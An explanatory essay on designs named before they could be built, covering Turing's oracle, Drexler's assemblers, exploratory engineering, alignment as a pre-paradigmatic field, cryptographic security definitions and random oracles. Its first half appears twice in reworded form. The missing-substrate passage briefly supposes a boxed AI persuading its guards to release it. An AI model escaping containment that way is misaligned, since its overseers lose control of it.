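# Designs named before they could be built: which became useful in computing and AI safety, and why

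## What does it mean to name a design before anyone can build it?

Researchers in computing and AI safety often describe, name and study systems that nobody can yet build. Alan Turing did this in 1939 with the oracle machine, an abstract computer that gets correct answers to some fixed problem in a single step. Cryptographers did the same in the 1980s with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Writers on AI risk described the boxed AI, which is cut off from the world except through a few narrow channels, and the tripwire, a test or monitor that triggers a set response, such as a shutdown, when it detects a danger sign. Some of these designs now run on ordinary computers and others never will, though a few of those have still been useful.

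Of two designs from outside computing, one was eventually built and the other has not been. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation of rocket motion to argue that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel. A rocket first went to space 41 years later, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). In 1992 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a long technical study of machines, called assemblers, that would build products one molecule at a time. Nobody has built one, and Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, found only a handful of relevant published experiments. Both men calculated from accepted physics, so careful calculation alone can't explain the different outcomes.

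### Why nobody can build it

A design class is a kind of system defined by what it must and must not do, whether or not an example exists. Arthur C. Clarke described one when he proposed three satellites, fixed in the sky above the equator, that would relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe. Epoch AI puts his proposal about 19 years ahead of the first real example. Clarke pictured space stations with crews, and today's relay satellites have none. They still count as his design because carrying a crew was not part of what the relay had to do. The choice of what to include in the definition can matter a lot, because a loose enough definition fits almost any later machine and a tight enough one fits none.

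A design class may be out of reach because of a *missing technique*. Physics allows it and people know roughly what they want to make, but they lack the means to make it. Drexler's example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is again the rocket. Early in the twentieth century, physicists understood rocket propulsion well, but no one had the engineering skill and metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles.

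A different problem is a *missing substrate*, where the builder has the skill but the thing the design is for does not exist yet. Anyone in 1990 could have locked a computer in a sealed room, but no AI was capable enough to need one. The designer also has no way to test the room, because containing a chess program gives no evidence about whether the room would contain an AI that could persuade its guards to release it.

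A design is *impossible in principle* if its definition conflicts with a law of nature or a theorem. For example, no one can build a machine that violates the second law of thermodynamics. In computing, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops. An impossibility result applies only to the definition as stated, and a small change to the definition can escape it. If the programs have a fixed, finite memory, another program can in principle decide whether they stop, because a machine with finitely many states must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever.

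People at the time easily confuse these reasons. Lord Kelvin was wrong about heavier-than-air flight, as Phoenix points out in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*; he mistook a missing technique for an impossibility. Inventors of perpetual motion machines make the opposite mistake. Other cases are hard to classify. The electrical relay dates from the 1820s, and the idea of a mechanical computer that follows a stored program came only a few years later, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*. Yet engineers built relay computers only about a century after that. Engineers had long had the parts but lacked a theory of computation that explained how to use them, which counts as a missing technique only if "technique" includes ideas.

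### What can become of it

A named design can end up in several ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built as specified | Someone builds a system that meets the full definition | Clarke's relay satellites |
| Built as a weakened version | Builders drop or relax part of the definition | A "boxed" AI that still exchanges text with the public |
| Used as a tool of proof or thought | Researchers reason with the design and need no working example | Turing's oracle machine |
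| Adopted as a requirement or vocabulary | Companies or regulators write the idea into rules, or borrow its name for what they do | Tripwires in AI safety policies |
| Ruled out | A proof shows that no system can meet the definition | A program that decides whether any program stops |

One design can have more than one of these outcomes. An oracle that solves Turing's halting problem can't be built as a program, but it has been valuable in proofs for decades. So showing that nobody can ever build a design isn't enough to show that it was a waste of time.

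A design has stalled when, after many years, it has no instance, no productive weakened version and little use as a tool of thought. How many years is a matter of judgement. The space rocket had not stalled in 1930, 27 years after Tsiolkovsky's argument, because Robert Goddard had flown a small liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and engineers could improve on it step by step. The assembler seems closer to having stalled. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to it: making chemical reactions happen by mechanical placement, building a three-dimensional structure that way, then motors, then assemblers, then an object large enough to see. Researchers have reached the first. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2003 a Japanese group picked up single silicon atoms from a surface and put them down again. These partial instances fall far short of an assembler.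 A theoretical paper of 2008 proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed it up. The assembler has narrowly avoided stalling completely, because people still use it as a tool of thought.

New developments in other fields can revive a design that has been called "stalled". The label describes the surrounding technology and people's interest at a particular date. *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* (Drexler, 2024) argues that deep learning's successes in protein engineering have opened a path to molecular machinery. Drexler is hardly a neutral judge of his own idea, and opening a path would not mean the machinery had been built. But the missing technique for a design does sometimes come from researchers who were working on something else.

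### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called his method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. It is the study of systems that known physics allows but current manufacturing cannot produce. Drexler describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" (quoted in Robin Hanson, *My Critique Of Drexler*, 2013).

Tsiolkovsky's rocket shows how this works. His equation is

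Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. Escape from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5, so the rocket must start out roughly twelve times as heavy as it finishes (ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb). That is hard but thinkable. Gunpowder gives about 1 kilometre per second at best, and the ratio comes out above 70,000. With a pencil, and without a workshop, one can tell a promising design from a hopeless one.

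To keep such work honest, Drexler ruled out any device that would need materials stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. His aim, as stated in the appendix on method that Phoenix quotes, was only "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable". If a crude and cautious design works on paper, the best possible design is at least that good. This argument doesn't require guessing what the eventual machine will look like.

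The method does not predict when a design will be built. Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, observes that Drexler's conclusions fit equally well with nanotechnology arriving after several more centuries of ordinary growth. His own guess in 2013 was one to three centuries. Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, grants that the proposals do not obviously break physical laws but sees serious difficulties in them. Phoenix replies to critics in general that anyone who calls the work impossible should name a specific error. That is a fair answer to claims of impossibility, but it gives an investor or a government no reason to expect results, since a design may contain no error and still be too hard to make. The successes are also poor evidence about the odds. Epoch AI, which defends exploratory engineering and wants more of it, acknowledges that it selected its rockets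 and satellites to make the point, and that a full list of failed attempts might make the record look much less encouraging.

A stricter limit, which matters more for AI, is that exploratory engineering only works on top of mature theory. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, excluded wormhole design, because the physics is too new, and promises of great advances in long-range weather forecasting, because those would need discoveries that no one has made. There is no mature theory of how a highly capable trained model will behave, so a proposal that assumes, say, a monitor able to recognise deception in any future AI is closer to Szabo's weather forecasting example than to Tsiolkovsky's rocket.

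Parts of computing are better placed. Szabo saw theoretical computer science as a special case of the same activity, and the first major form it took in academia. Theorists start from an abstract computer instead of the laws of physics, work out what is easy, hard or impossible to compute, and leave construction to others.

### Working without a paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is an achievement, or a set of them, that a research community accepts as a model for further work. It brings shared concepts and methods, and some agreement on which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Kuhn called research inside a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to puzzle-solving, because the researcher can expect a solution to exist. When enough results accumulate that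 the paradigm can't explain, researchers lose confidence in it and may replace it with a new one. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools each argue from their own foundations, and one school may see no significance in a result that excites another.

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, is often put in this early stage. The short note *Pre-paradigmatic* gives the term's usual meaning, which is that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems they care about but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Readers of a new result in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, can usually tell where it fits without knowing who wrote it, but it often helps to know the author's school of thought before reading an alignment paper.

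Standards of evidence are unsettled too. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. In a red-team study, outsiders deliberately try to make the system fail. Ten papers and one coder provide limited evidence, but zero out of ten makes it unlikely that citing such outside checks is common.

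I think people can use the word "pre-paradigmatic" to excuse a lack of progress, but the word doesn't imply that excuse. They can argue that alignment has no agreed measure of success because it is young, so no number of bad years can count against it. Kuhn's scheme doesn't rule this argument out, because it sets no date by which a field must mature.

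## What does it mean to name a design before anyone can build it?

Researchers in computing and AI safety often describe, name and study kinds of systems that nobody can yet build. In 1939, Alan Turing described the oracle machine, an abstract computer that gets correct answers to some fixed problem in a single step. In the 1980s, cryptographers introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Writers on AI risk have described the boxed AI, which is cut off from the world except through a few narrow channels, and the tripwire, a test or monitor that triggers a set response, such as a shutdown, when it detects a sign of danger. Some of these designs now run on ordinary computers, and a few of those that never will have still proved useful.

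Two designs from outside computing had different outcomes: one was eventually built and the other hasn't been. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued from an equation of rocket motion that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel. A rocket first reached space 41 years later, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). In 1992 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a long technical study of assemblers, machines that would make products by putting molecules together one at a time. Nobody has built one, and Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, found only a handful of relevant published experiments. Both men calculated from accepted physics, so careful calculation alone can't explain the different outcomes.

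### Why nobody can build it

A design class is a kind of system defined by what it must and must not do, whether or not an example exists. Arthur C. Clarke described one when he proposed three satellites, fixed in the sky above the equator, that would relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole globe. Epoch AI estimates that his proposal came about 19 years before the real satellites. Clarke pictured space stations with crews, but today's satellites still count as his design without them, because the crew was not part of what the relay had to do. Whether a later machine counts as an example of a design depends on how strict the definition is, which can be loose enough to include almost any machine or strict enough to exclude them all.

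A design class may be out of reach because of a *missing technique*. Physics allows it, and people know roughly what they want to make, but they lack the means to make it. Drexler's own example is again the rocket. In a passage that Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes, he says that early in the twentieth century physicists understood rocket propulsion well, but no one had the engineering skill and metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles.

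A *missing substrate* is a different problem, in which the builder has the skill but lacks the object the design is for. Anyone in 1990 could have locked a computer in a sealed room, but no AI of the time was capable enough to need one. The designer of such a room also has no way to test it, since containing a chess program gives no evidence that the room would contain an AI able to persuade its guards to let it out.

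A design can also be *impossible in principle*, meaning that its definition conflicts with a law of nature or a theorem. No one can build a machine that violates the second law of thermodynamics, for example. In computing, Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops. Such a result applies to the definition as stated, and a small change to the definition can avoid it. For instance, if the programs being checked have a fixed, finite memory, another program can in principle decide whether they stop, because a machine with finitely many states must either halt or repeat a state.

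People at the time easily confuse these reasons. Phoenix points out in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* that Lord Kelvin was wrong about heavier-than-air flight. Kelvin mistook a missing technique for an impossibility, and inventors of perpetual motion machines make the opposite mistake. Some cases are harder to classify. According to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, the electrical relay dates from the 1820s, and the idea of a mechanical computer that follows a stored program came only a few years later. Yet engineers didn't build relay computers until about a century after that. They had the parts but lacked a theory of computation to show how to use them, which counts as a missing technique only if "technique" includes ideas.

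### What can become of it

A named design can end up in several ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Built as specified | Someone builds a system that meets the full definition | Clarke's relay satellites |
| Built as a weakened version | Builders drop or relax part of the definition | A "boxed" AI that still exchanges text with the public |
| Used as a tool of proof or thought | Researchers reason with the design and need no working example | Turing's oracle machine |
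| Adopted as a requirement or vocabulary | Companies or regulators write the idea into rules, or borrow its name for what they do | Tripwires in AI safety policies |
| Ruled out | A proof shows that no system can meet the definition | A program that decides whether any program stops |

A design can have more than one of these outcomes. No program can do what an oracle for Turing's halting problem does, but theorists have used that oracle in proofs for decades. So showing that a design can never be built doesn't show that it was a waste of time.

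A design has stalled if, after many years, nobody has built it, it has no useful weaker version, and it does little to help people think. How many years is a matter of judgement. The space rocket had not stalled in 1930, 27 years after Tsiolkovsky's argument, because Robert Goddard had flown a small liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 that engineers could improve step by step.

The assembler looks worse. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to it: making chemical reactions happen by mechanical placement, building a three-dimensional structure that way, then building motors, assemblers, and finally an object of everyday size. Researchers have reached the first. In 1990 a team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2003 a Japanese group picked up single silicon atoms from a surface and put them down again. The silicon work is a partial instance, since it meets the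 definition of the first milestone but falls far short of an assembler. A 2008 theoretical paper proposed a set of tools for building diamond, but Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed it up. The assembler still narrowly escapes the full verdict because people have continued to use it in their thinking.

New developments in other fields can revive a "stalled" design, because the word describes the state of the surrounding technology, and of people's interest, at some date. Drexler (2024), in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, argued that deep learning's successes in protein engineering had opened a path to molecular machinery. He is hardly a neutral judge of his own idea, and the machinery would still have to be built. But designs do sometimes revive when people in another field develop the missing technique while working on something else.

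### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called his method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. It is the study of systems that known physics allows but current manufacturing cannot produce. Drexler describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", a line Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013).

Tsiolkovsky's rocket shows how this works. His equation is

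Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. Escape from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5, so the rocket must start out roughly twelve times as heavy as it finishes (ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb). That is hard but thinkable. Black powder gives an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second or less, and the ratio comes out above 70,000. With a pencil, and without a workshop, one can tell a promising design from a hopeless one.

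To keep such work rigorous, Drexler excluded any device that would need materials stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. His goal, stated in the appendix on method that Phoenix quotes, was only "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable". If a crude and cautious design works on paper, the best possible design is at least that good, so nobody has to guess what the eventual machine will look like.

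The method doesn't predict when a design will be built. Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, observes that Drexler's basic conclusions are equally consistent with nanotechnology maturing only after a few more centuries of ordinary growth. In 2013, he guessed it would take one to three centuries. Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, grants that the proposals do not obviously break physical laws, but still sees difficulties in them. Phoenix replies to critics that anyone who calls the work impossible should name a specific error. That is a fair answer to claims of impossibility, but it gives an investor or a government little reason to expect results, since a design may contain no error and still be too hard to make. The famous successes are also poor evidence about the odds. Epoch AI, which wants more exploratory engineering, acknowledges that it chose its examples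 of rockets and satellites to make the point, and that the record might look far worse if all the failed attempts were visible.

Exploratory engineering is more limited in AI because it requires mature theory, and there is no mature theory of how a highly capable trained model will behave. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, excluded designing wormholes from the method because the physics is too new, and predicting great advances in weather forecasting because they would need scientific discoveries that no one has made. A proposal that assumes, say, a monitor able to recognise deception in any future AI is closer to the weather forecasting example than to Tsiolkovsky's rocket, because it also depends on science that does not yet exist.

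Parts of computing are better placed. Szabo saw theoretical computer science as a special case of the same activity and as its first major academic form. The field starts from an abstract computer instead of the laws of physics, works out what is easy, hard or impossible, and leaves construction to others.

### Working without a paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern sense in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is one or more achievements that a research community accepts as a model for further work. It gives researchers shared concepts and methods, and some agreement on which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Kuhn called research inside a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to puzzle-solving, because researchers can expect a solution to exist. When enough results accumulate that the paradigm can't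 explain, researchers lose confidence in it and a new one may replace it. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools each argue from their own foundations, so a result that impresses one school may not matter to another.

Many researchers place AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, at this early stage. The short note *Pre-paradigmatic* gives the usual meaning, which is that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, although its members broadly agree on the cluster of problems they care about. It often helps to know the author's school before reading an alignment paper, whereas readers can usually see where a new result fits in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, without knowing who wrote it.

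Standards of evidence are unsettled as well. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (an attempt by outsiders to make the system fail) of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but zero out of ten makes it unlikely that citing such checks is common.

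Calling alignment "pre-paradigmatic" ought to lower an outsider's confidence in any particular alignment proposal, because most work from before a field's first paradigm does not survive. People can also use the word to excuse a lack of progress. If alignment has no agreed measure of success because it is young, then no number of bad years can count against it, and Kuhn's scheme sets no date by which a field has to mature.

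Not all insiders find it comforting either. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, calls the hope of a transition to a paradigm "basically dead" and criticizes most researchers for working on what is easy to study. *What just happened?* argues that a paradigm did arrive, a "pragmatic" one that grew up around the leading AI companies, and that it failed. Both essays describe a large group of people working in similar ways on what the essays consider the wrong things. On Kuhn's account, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that its rivals also thought were pressing, so the number of people following it doesn't settle whether it is one.

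All this makes a named design harder to judge. Alignment lacks the established tests that researchers in a settled field would apply soon after a new class of design is published. People can mistake a good name for progress because they haven't agreed on what failure would look like.

### Stating what must never happen

Cryptographers worked out a precise way to say what a system must never allow. It takes three ideas.

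The first is efficient computation. Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same machine about 40 trillion years. The convention is crude, since an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps also counts as efficient and nobody could run it. Theorists keep the convention because it hardly depends on the details of the computer, and because an efficient program that calls another efficient program a modest number of times is still efficient.

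An *adversary* is any algorithm meant to make the system fail. The cryptographer specifies what information it can access, what it can request and how long it can run, but not what strategy it uses, so the designer doesn't have to guess the attack.

A *security definition* then states what no efficient adversary can do. For encryption, the definition is a game. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, a referee encrypts one chosen at random, and the adversary has to say which. Blind guessing wins half the time. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary wins with probability at most 1/2 + ε(n), where n is the key length and ε(n) is *negligible*. This means that as n grows, ε(n) eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and 1 over any other fixed power of n.

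Because the definition includes the word "every", testing cannot prove that a scheme meets it. However many attacks fail, one that no one has tried might succeed. Cryptographers therefore argue by reduction. They show how to turn any successful adversary into an efficient method for solving a problem that they believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. The conclusion holds only if the problem is in fact hard, and only for attacks that the game allows. The game does not cover an attacker who measures the power consumption of the chip.

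A security definition specifies a class of designs exactly, and a cryptographer can write one before any scheme satisfies it. Navaie describes alignment in much the same terms, as showing what a system cannot be made to do, and concedes that no finite set of tests can establish this for a general-purpose AI. Cryptographers get around the limits of testing by proving properties of schemes that people wrote line by line. But a large AI model contains billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by a person, and "harmful behaviour" has no definition nearly as precise as whether an attacker can guess which of two messages was encrypted.

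## How did Turing's oracle become useful when it cannot be built?

Turing introduced the oracle machine in about a page of *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at Princeton. Much of the paper concerns what he called number-theoretic problems, which are questions of whether some simple calculation gives zero for infinitely many whole numbers. One example is whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. To show that harder problems exist, Turing supposed he had "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems; a kind of oracle". He declined to say how it worked, except that it "cannot be a machine".

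Apart from its oracle, Turing's o-machine is an ordinary Turing machine. It follows a finite table that lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write on its tape, where to move and which state to enter next. The o-machine also has one extra state that the table does not cover. When the machine enters that state, a marked stretch of tape counts as a yes-or-no question, and the machine moves to one state if the true answer is yes and to another if it is no.

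Later writers usually give the machine an oracle for the halting problem instead, and any other problem will do. If the problem is one that a program can solve, the oracle is just a subroutine, though perhaps an unrealistically fast one. Only an oracle for an unsolvable problem is impossible to build as a program. (The oracle AI of the safety literature shares the name and the question-and-answer form, and nothing else.)

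### What a halting oracle cannot decide

Let H be the halting oracle for ordinary programs. Even with access to H, a machine cannot predict what every computer, including itself, will do.

1. Suppose that D is a program that may consult H, and that D correctly decides whether any program M that may consult H stops on any given input.
2. Use D to build another program, E. Given the text of a program M, E runs D to find out whether M stops when its input is its own text. If D's answer is yes, E loops forever. If D's answer is no, E stops at once.
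3. E consults H only through D, so E is one of the programs that D is supposed to judge. Run E on its own text.
4. If E stops, D must have answered that E does not stop, and D was wrong. If E loops forever, D must have answered that E stops, and D was wrong again. So there is no such D.

H doesn't help here because it answers questions only about programs that have no oracle, and E has one. The argument also uses no fact about H. The lecture notes *Complexity relative to an oracle* make this point about the 1936 proof, which works unchanged whatever oracle is added. Turing proved his own version on the page where he introduced the o-machine, showing that no o-machine can decide which o-machines go on printing digits forever. This gave him his example of a problem harder than any number-theoretic one, so the oracle was already useful by the end of the section that introduced it.

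A stronger oracle, H′, would solve the halting problem for programs with access to H. Programs with access to H′ have their own halting problem, which needs an oracle H″, and so on without end. The levels correspond to different questions. H can determine whether a program stops on one particular input, and H′ can also determine whether it stops on every input, which H cannot. Turing's original oracle was as strong as H′.

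### Degrees of unsolvability

Hardly anyone took up Turing's oracle for five years. Soare (2008), in *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, calls the passage about it "a tiny and obscure part" of Turing's paper. Turing went to work on codebreaking the year the paper came out and never returned to oracles.

The logician Emil Post revived Turing's oracle at the end of a 1944 paper on sets of whole numbers. A set B is *Turing reducible* to a set A, written B ≤ᴛ A, if a machine with an oracle for A can decide which numbers belong to B. The machine can query the oracle only finitely many times before it stops, but it can choose each query based on earlier answers. Two sets have the same *degree of unsolvability* if each is reducible to the other. Mathematicians could now ask whether one unsolvable problem was harder than another, where before they could only say that both were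 unsolvable.

In a footnote, Post calls the oracle a picturesque suggestion and adds that the "if" of mathematics is "more conducive to the development of a theory". That "if" largely explains why it never mattered that nobody could build an oracle. "B is reducible to A" means that *if* one had the answers about A, one could work out the answers about B. This can be proved even if nobody will ever have the answers about A.

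Post also posed a question that occupied researchers in the field. A set is *computably enumerable* if a program can list its members, even if no program can tell in general that a number will never appear. The halting problem gives such a set, and no other such set is harder. Post asked whether any undecidable computably enumerable set is strictly easier than the halting problem, and wrote that he was "completely on the fence". He thought the answer had practical value. Mathematicians usually show that a new problem is unsolvable by reducing a known unsolvable problem to it, and if all undecidable computably enumerable sets were equally hard, that method would in principle always be available for them.

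Not every undecidable computably enumerable set is as hard as the halting problem. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved this in the mid-1950s, solving Post's problem, by constructing two computably enumerable sets, neither of which is reducible to the other. Both sets must therefore be undecidable but easier than the halting problem. The proofs built on a paper that Stephen Kleene wrote up from notes Post gave him shortly before Post's death, and published in 1954. The paper's method relies on the fact that any computation that stops has used only a finite part of its oracle. An oracle can therefore be constructed bit by bit, making sure that one machine after another fails to compute the reduction, without undoing earlier steps.

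### Two answers to P versus NP

Complexity theorists later used the same technique on the best-known question in their field, whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which a program can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a filled-in sudoku grid. Nearly all theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has published a proof.

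Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, gave the machines that define the classes P and NP the same oracle. They constructed an oracle A with which the two classes are equal and an oracle B with which they differ.

The oracle A solves one of the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Any problem that is in NP for machines with access to A can also be solved in polynomial memory without an oracle, by a program that tries the possible solutions one after another in the same memory and works out A's answers itself. Any problem solvable in polynomial memory can be turned quickly into a question for A, so a machine with access to A can solve it in polynomial time. P and NP are therefore the same for machines with access to A.

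The oracle B is a specially constructed set of strings of 0s and 1s. The problem that separates the classes is whether B contains any string of a given length n. This is in NP with access to B, because anyone who is handed such a string can check it with a single query. To keep it out of P, Baker and colleagues list all the polynomial-time machines and defeat them in turn:

- Choose a length n so great that no earlier stage has touched strings of that length, and so great that the current machine has time for fewer than 2ⁿ queries.
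- Run the machine on the question for length n, with B as it stands so far.
- If the machine's answer is yes, put no string of length n into B. If its answer is no, put in one string of that length that the machine did not query.

Either way the machine is wrong, and later stages use strings too long to affect its answer. If n is 100 and the machine has time for n³ steps, it can query at most a million of about 10³⁰ strings. Almost all of them are left unqueried, and any of those can be the hidden string.

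A program can compute both oracles, given enough time. What nobody could supply is the answer in a single step.

Results about imaginary oracles affect the real question because some proofs, like the halting proof above, work whatever oracle the machines have. Theorists say that such proofs *relativize*. A relativizing proof that P and NP differ would also prove that they differ with access to A, which is false. A relativizing proof that they are equal would fail in the same way with B. So no relativizing proof can settle the question. This excludes the two standard methods of the time, diagonalization (building a problem that defeats every machine on a list) and step-by-step simulation of one machine by another.

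Oracle results saved theorists a good deal of effort. Fortnow wrote in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) that complexity theorists had proved hundreds of results since 1975, and that all of them relativized except some about interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Theorists also used oracles to choose their problems. Beigel, Reingold and Spielman worked hard on one conjecture partly because no one had found an oracle that made it false, and they proved it with a relativizing argument.

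Oracles are a poor guide to what is true, though, as Fortnow had learned first-hand. In 1986 he and Michael Sipser built an oracle with which some problems in a class called co-NP have no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without the oracle. Three years later Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan proved that, without the oracle, every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof. The oracle had correctly shown that ordinary techniques could not prove this. The new proof used algebra, and Fortnow argues that its algebraic steps fail to relativize. He also warns that some theorems fail with an oracle for dull reasons, such as overly restrictive rules for writing questions on the oracle's tape.

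P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) discussed what a solution would do to encryption. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had considered it a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The 1975 obstacle still applies to P versus NP itself. A June 2026 blog post, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, cites it and illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately silly algorithm that looks for a large group of mutually connected points in a network by examining its eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the network. The algorithm obviously doesn't work, but a proof that P ≠ NP has to rule it out, along with infinitely many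 others that might never search for anything.

### The random oracle

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway brought the oracle into applied cryptography in 1993, in *Random Oracles are Practical*. Many cryptographic schemes use a hash function, a public program that turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. In the *random oracle model*, the cryptographer pretends that the hash function really is random. Everyone, including the attacker, can send inputs to an oracle, which returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string if an input repeats. Nobody could store such a function in full, because even if inputs and outputs were only 256 bits long, a table of its outputs would take up about 3 × 10⁷⁹ bits.

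A digital signature shows what this assumption makes possible. In the RSA system, the signer publishes a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. She keeps another exponent d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and taking the remainder after division by N, gives the original number back. The naive way to sign a message m, written as a number, is to compute

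s = mᵈ mod N

and anyone can check the signature by confirming that sᵉ mod N equals m. But a forger can simply pick s first and calculate m from it. The message will be gibberish, with a valid signature.

In a hash-and-sign scheme, the signer computes H(m)ᵈ mod N instead, where H is a hash function whose outputs range over the numbers below N. The forger can still pick s and calculate sᵉ mod N, but must then find a message whose hash equals the result.

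The proof that *no* efficient forger succeeds is a reduction to the problem of breaking RSA, which is to take a random number y and find the x for which xᵉ mod N equals y, without knowing d. The cryptographer runs the forger and plays the part of the oracle:

- When the forger asks for the hash of a message, the cryptographer usually picks a random r and returns rᵉ mod N. Then r is a valid signature on that message, and the cryptographer can hand it over if the forger asks for one.
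- For one message, picked at random, the cryptographer returns y as the hash.
- All these answers look equally random, so the forger cannot tell which message is special. If the forgery happens to be for that message, the forged signature is x.

If the forger asks the oracle about q messages and succeeds with probability ε, this method finds x with probability about ε/q. So signatures are hard to forge as long as RSA is hard to break.

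The proof's weak point is that it relies on the cryptographer choosing the oracle's answers, while a real hash function such as SHA-256 is a fixed program whose outputs no one can choose. The proof still shows that an attacker who treats the hash function as a black box will fail unless they can also break RSA. Any other attack has to exploit something about the particular hash function.

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi proved that such attacks can exist for *every* hash function. Their idea, somewhat simplified, is to take a secure signature scheme and add a trapdoor. Before signing a message, the signer treats the message as a program and runs it with its own text as input. If the result equals the hash of the message, the signer gives away the secret key. With a random oracle this is harmless, because a program that has no access to the oracle can only match its answer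 by luck, and for a 256-bit hash the chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ on each attempt. With a real hash function, the attacker submits the code of the hash function as the message. The code computes its own hash, the test succeeds, and the attacker gets the key. (The full construction needs more machinery to keep the signer's running time within bounds.)

So a proof in the random oracle model does not imply that any real version of the scheme is secure. The usual reply is that the example is contrived, since no sensible designer would have a signer run incoming messages as programs and then reveal the key. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their theorem meant for practice and ended the paper with three separate conclusions. In a 2015 retrospective, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that there was no evidence that reliance on random oracles had pointed to a real weakness in any protocol,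 and that some attempts to avoid them had made protocols weaker. This defense of random oracles is consistent with the theorem, but it rests on experience with the schemes people use, and new experience could change the verdict.

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system that designers had made non-interactive with the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces a checker's random challenges with hash values. For any hash function, they could construct a computation and a proof of a false result about it that the checker would accept. The attacker has to choose the computation, and the attack does not threaten ordinary hash-and-sign signatures. But the protocol had been in use, and its designers had not built it to fail, so the counterexamples are no longer all contrived.

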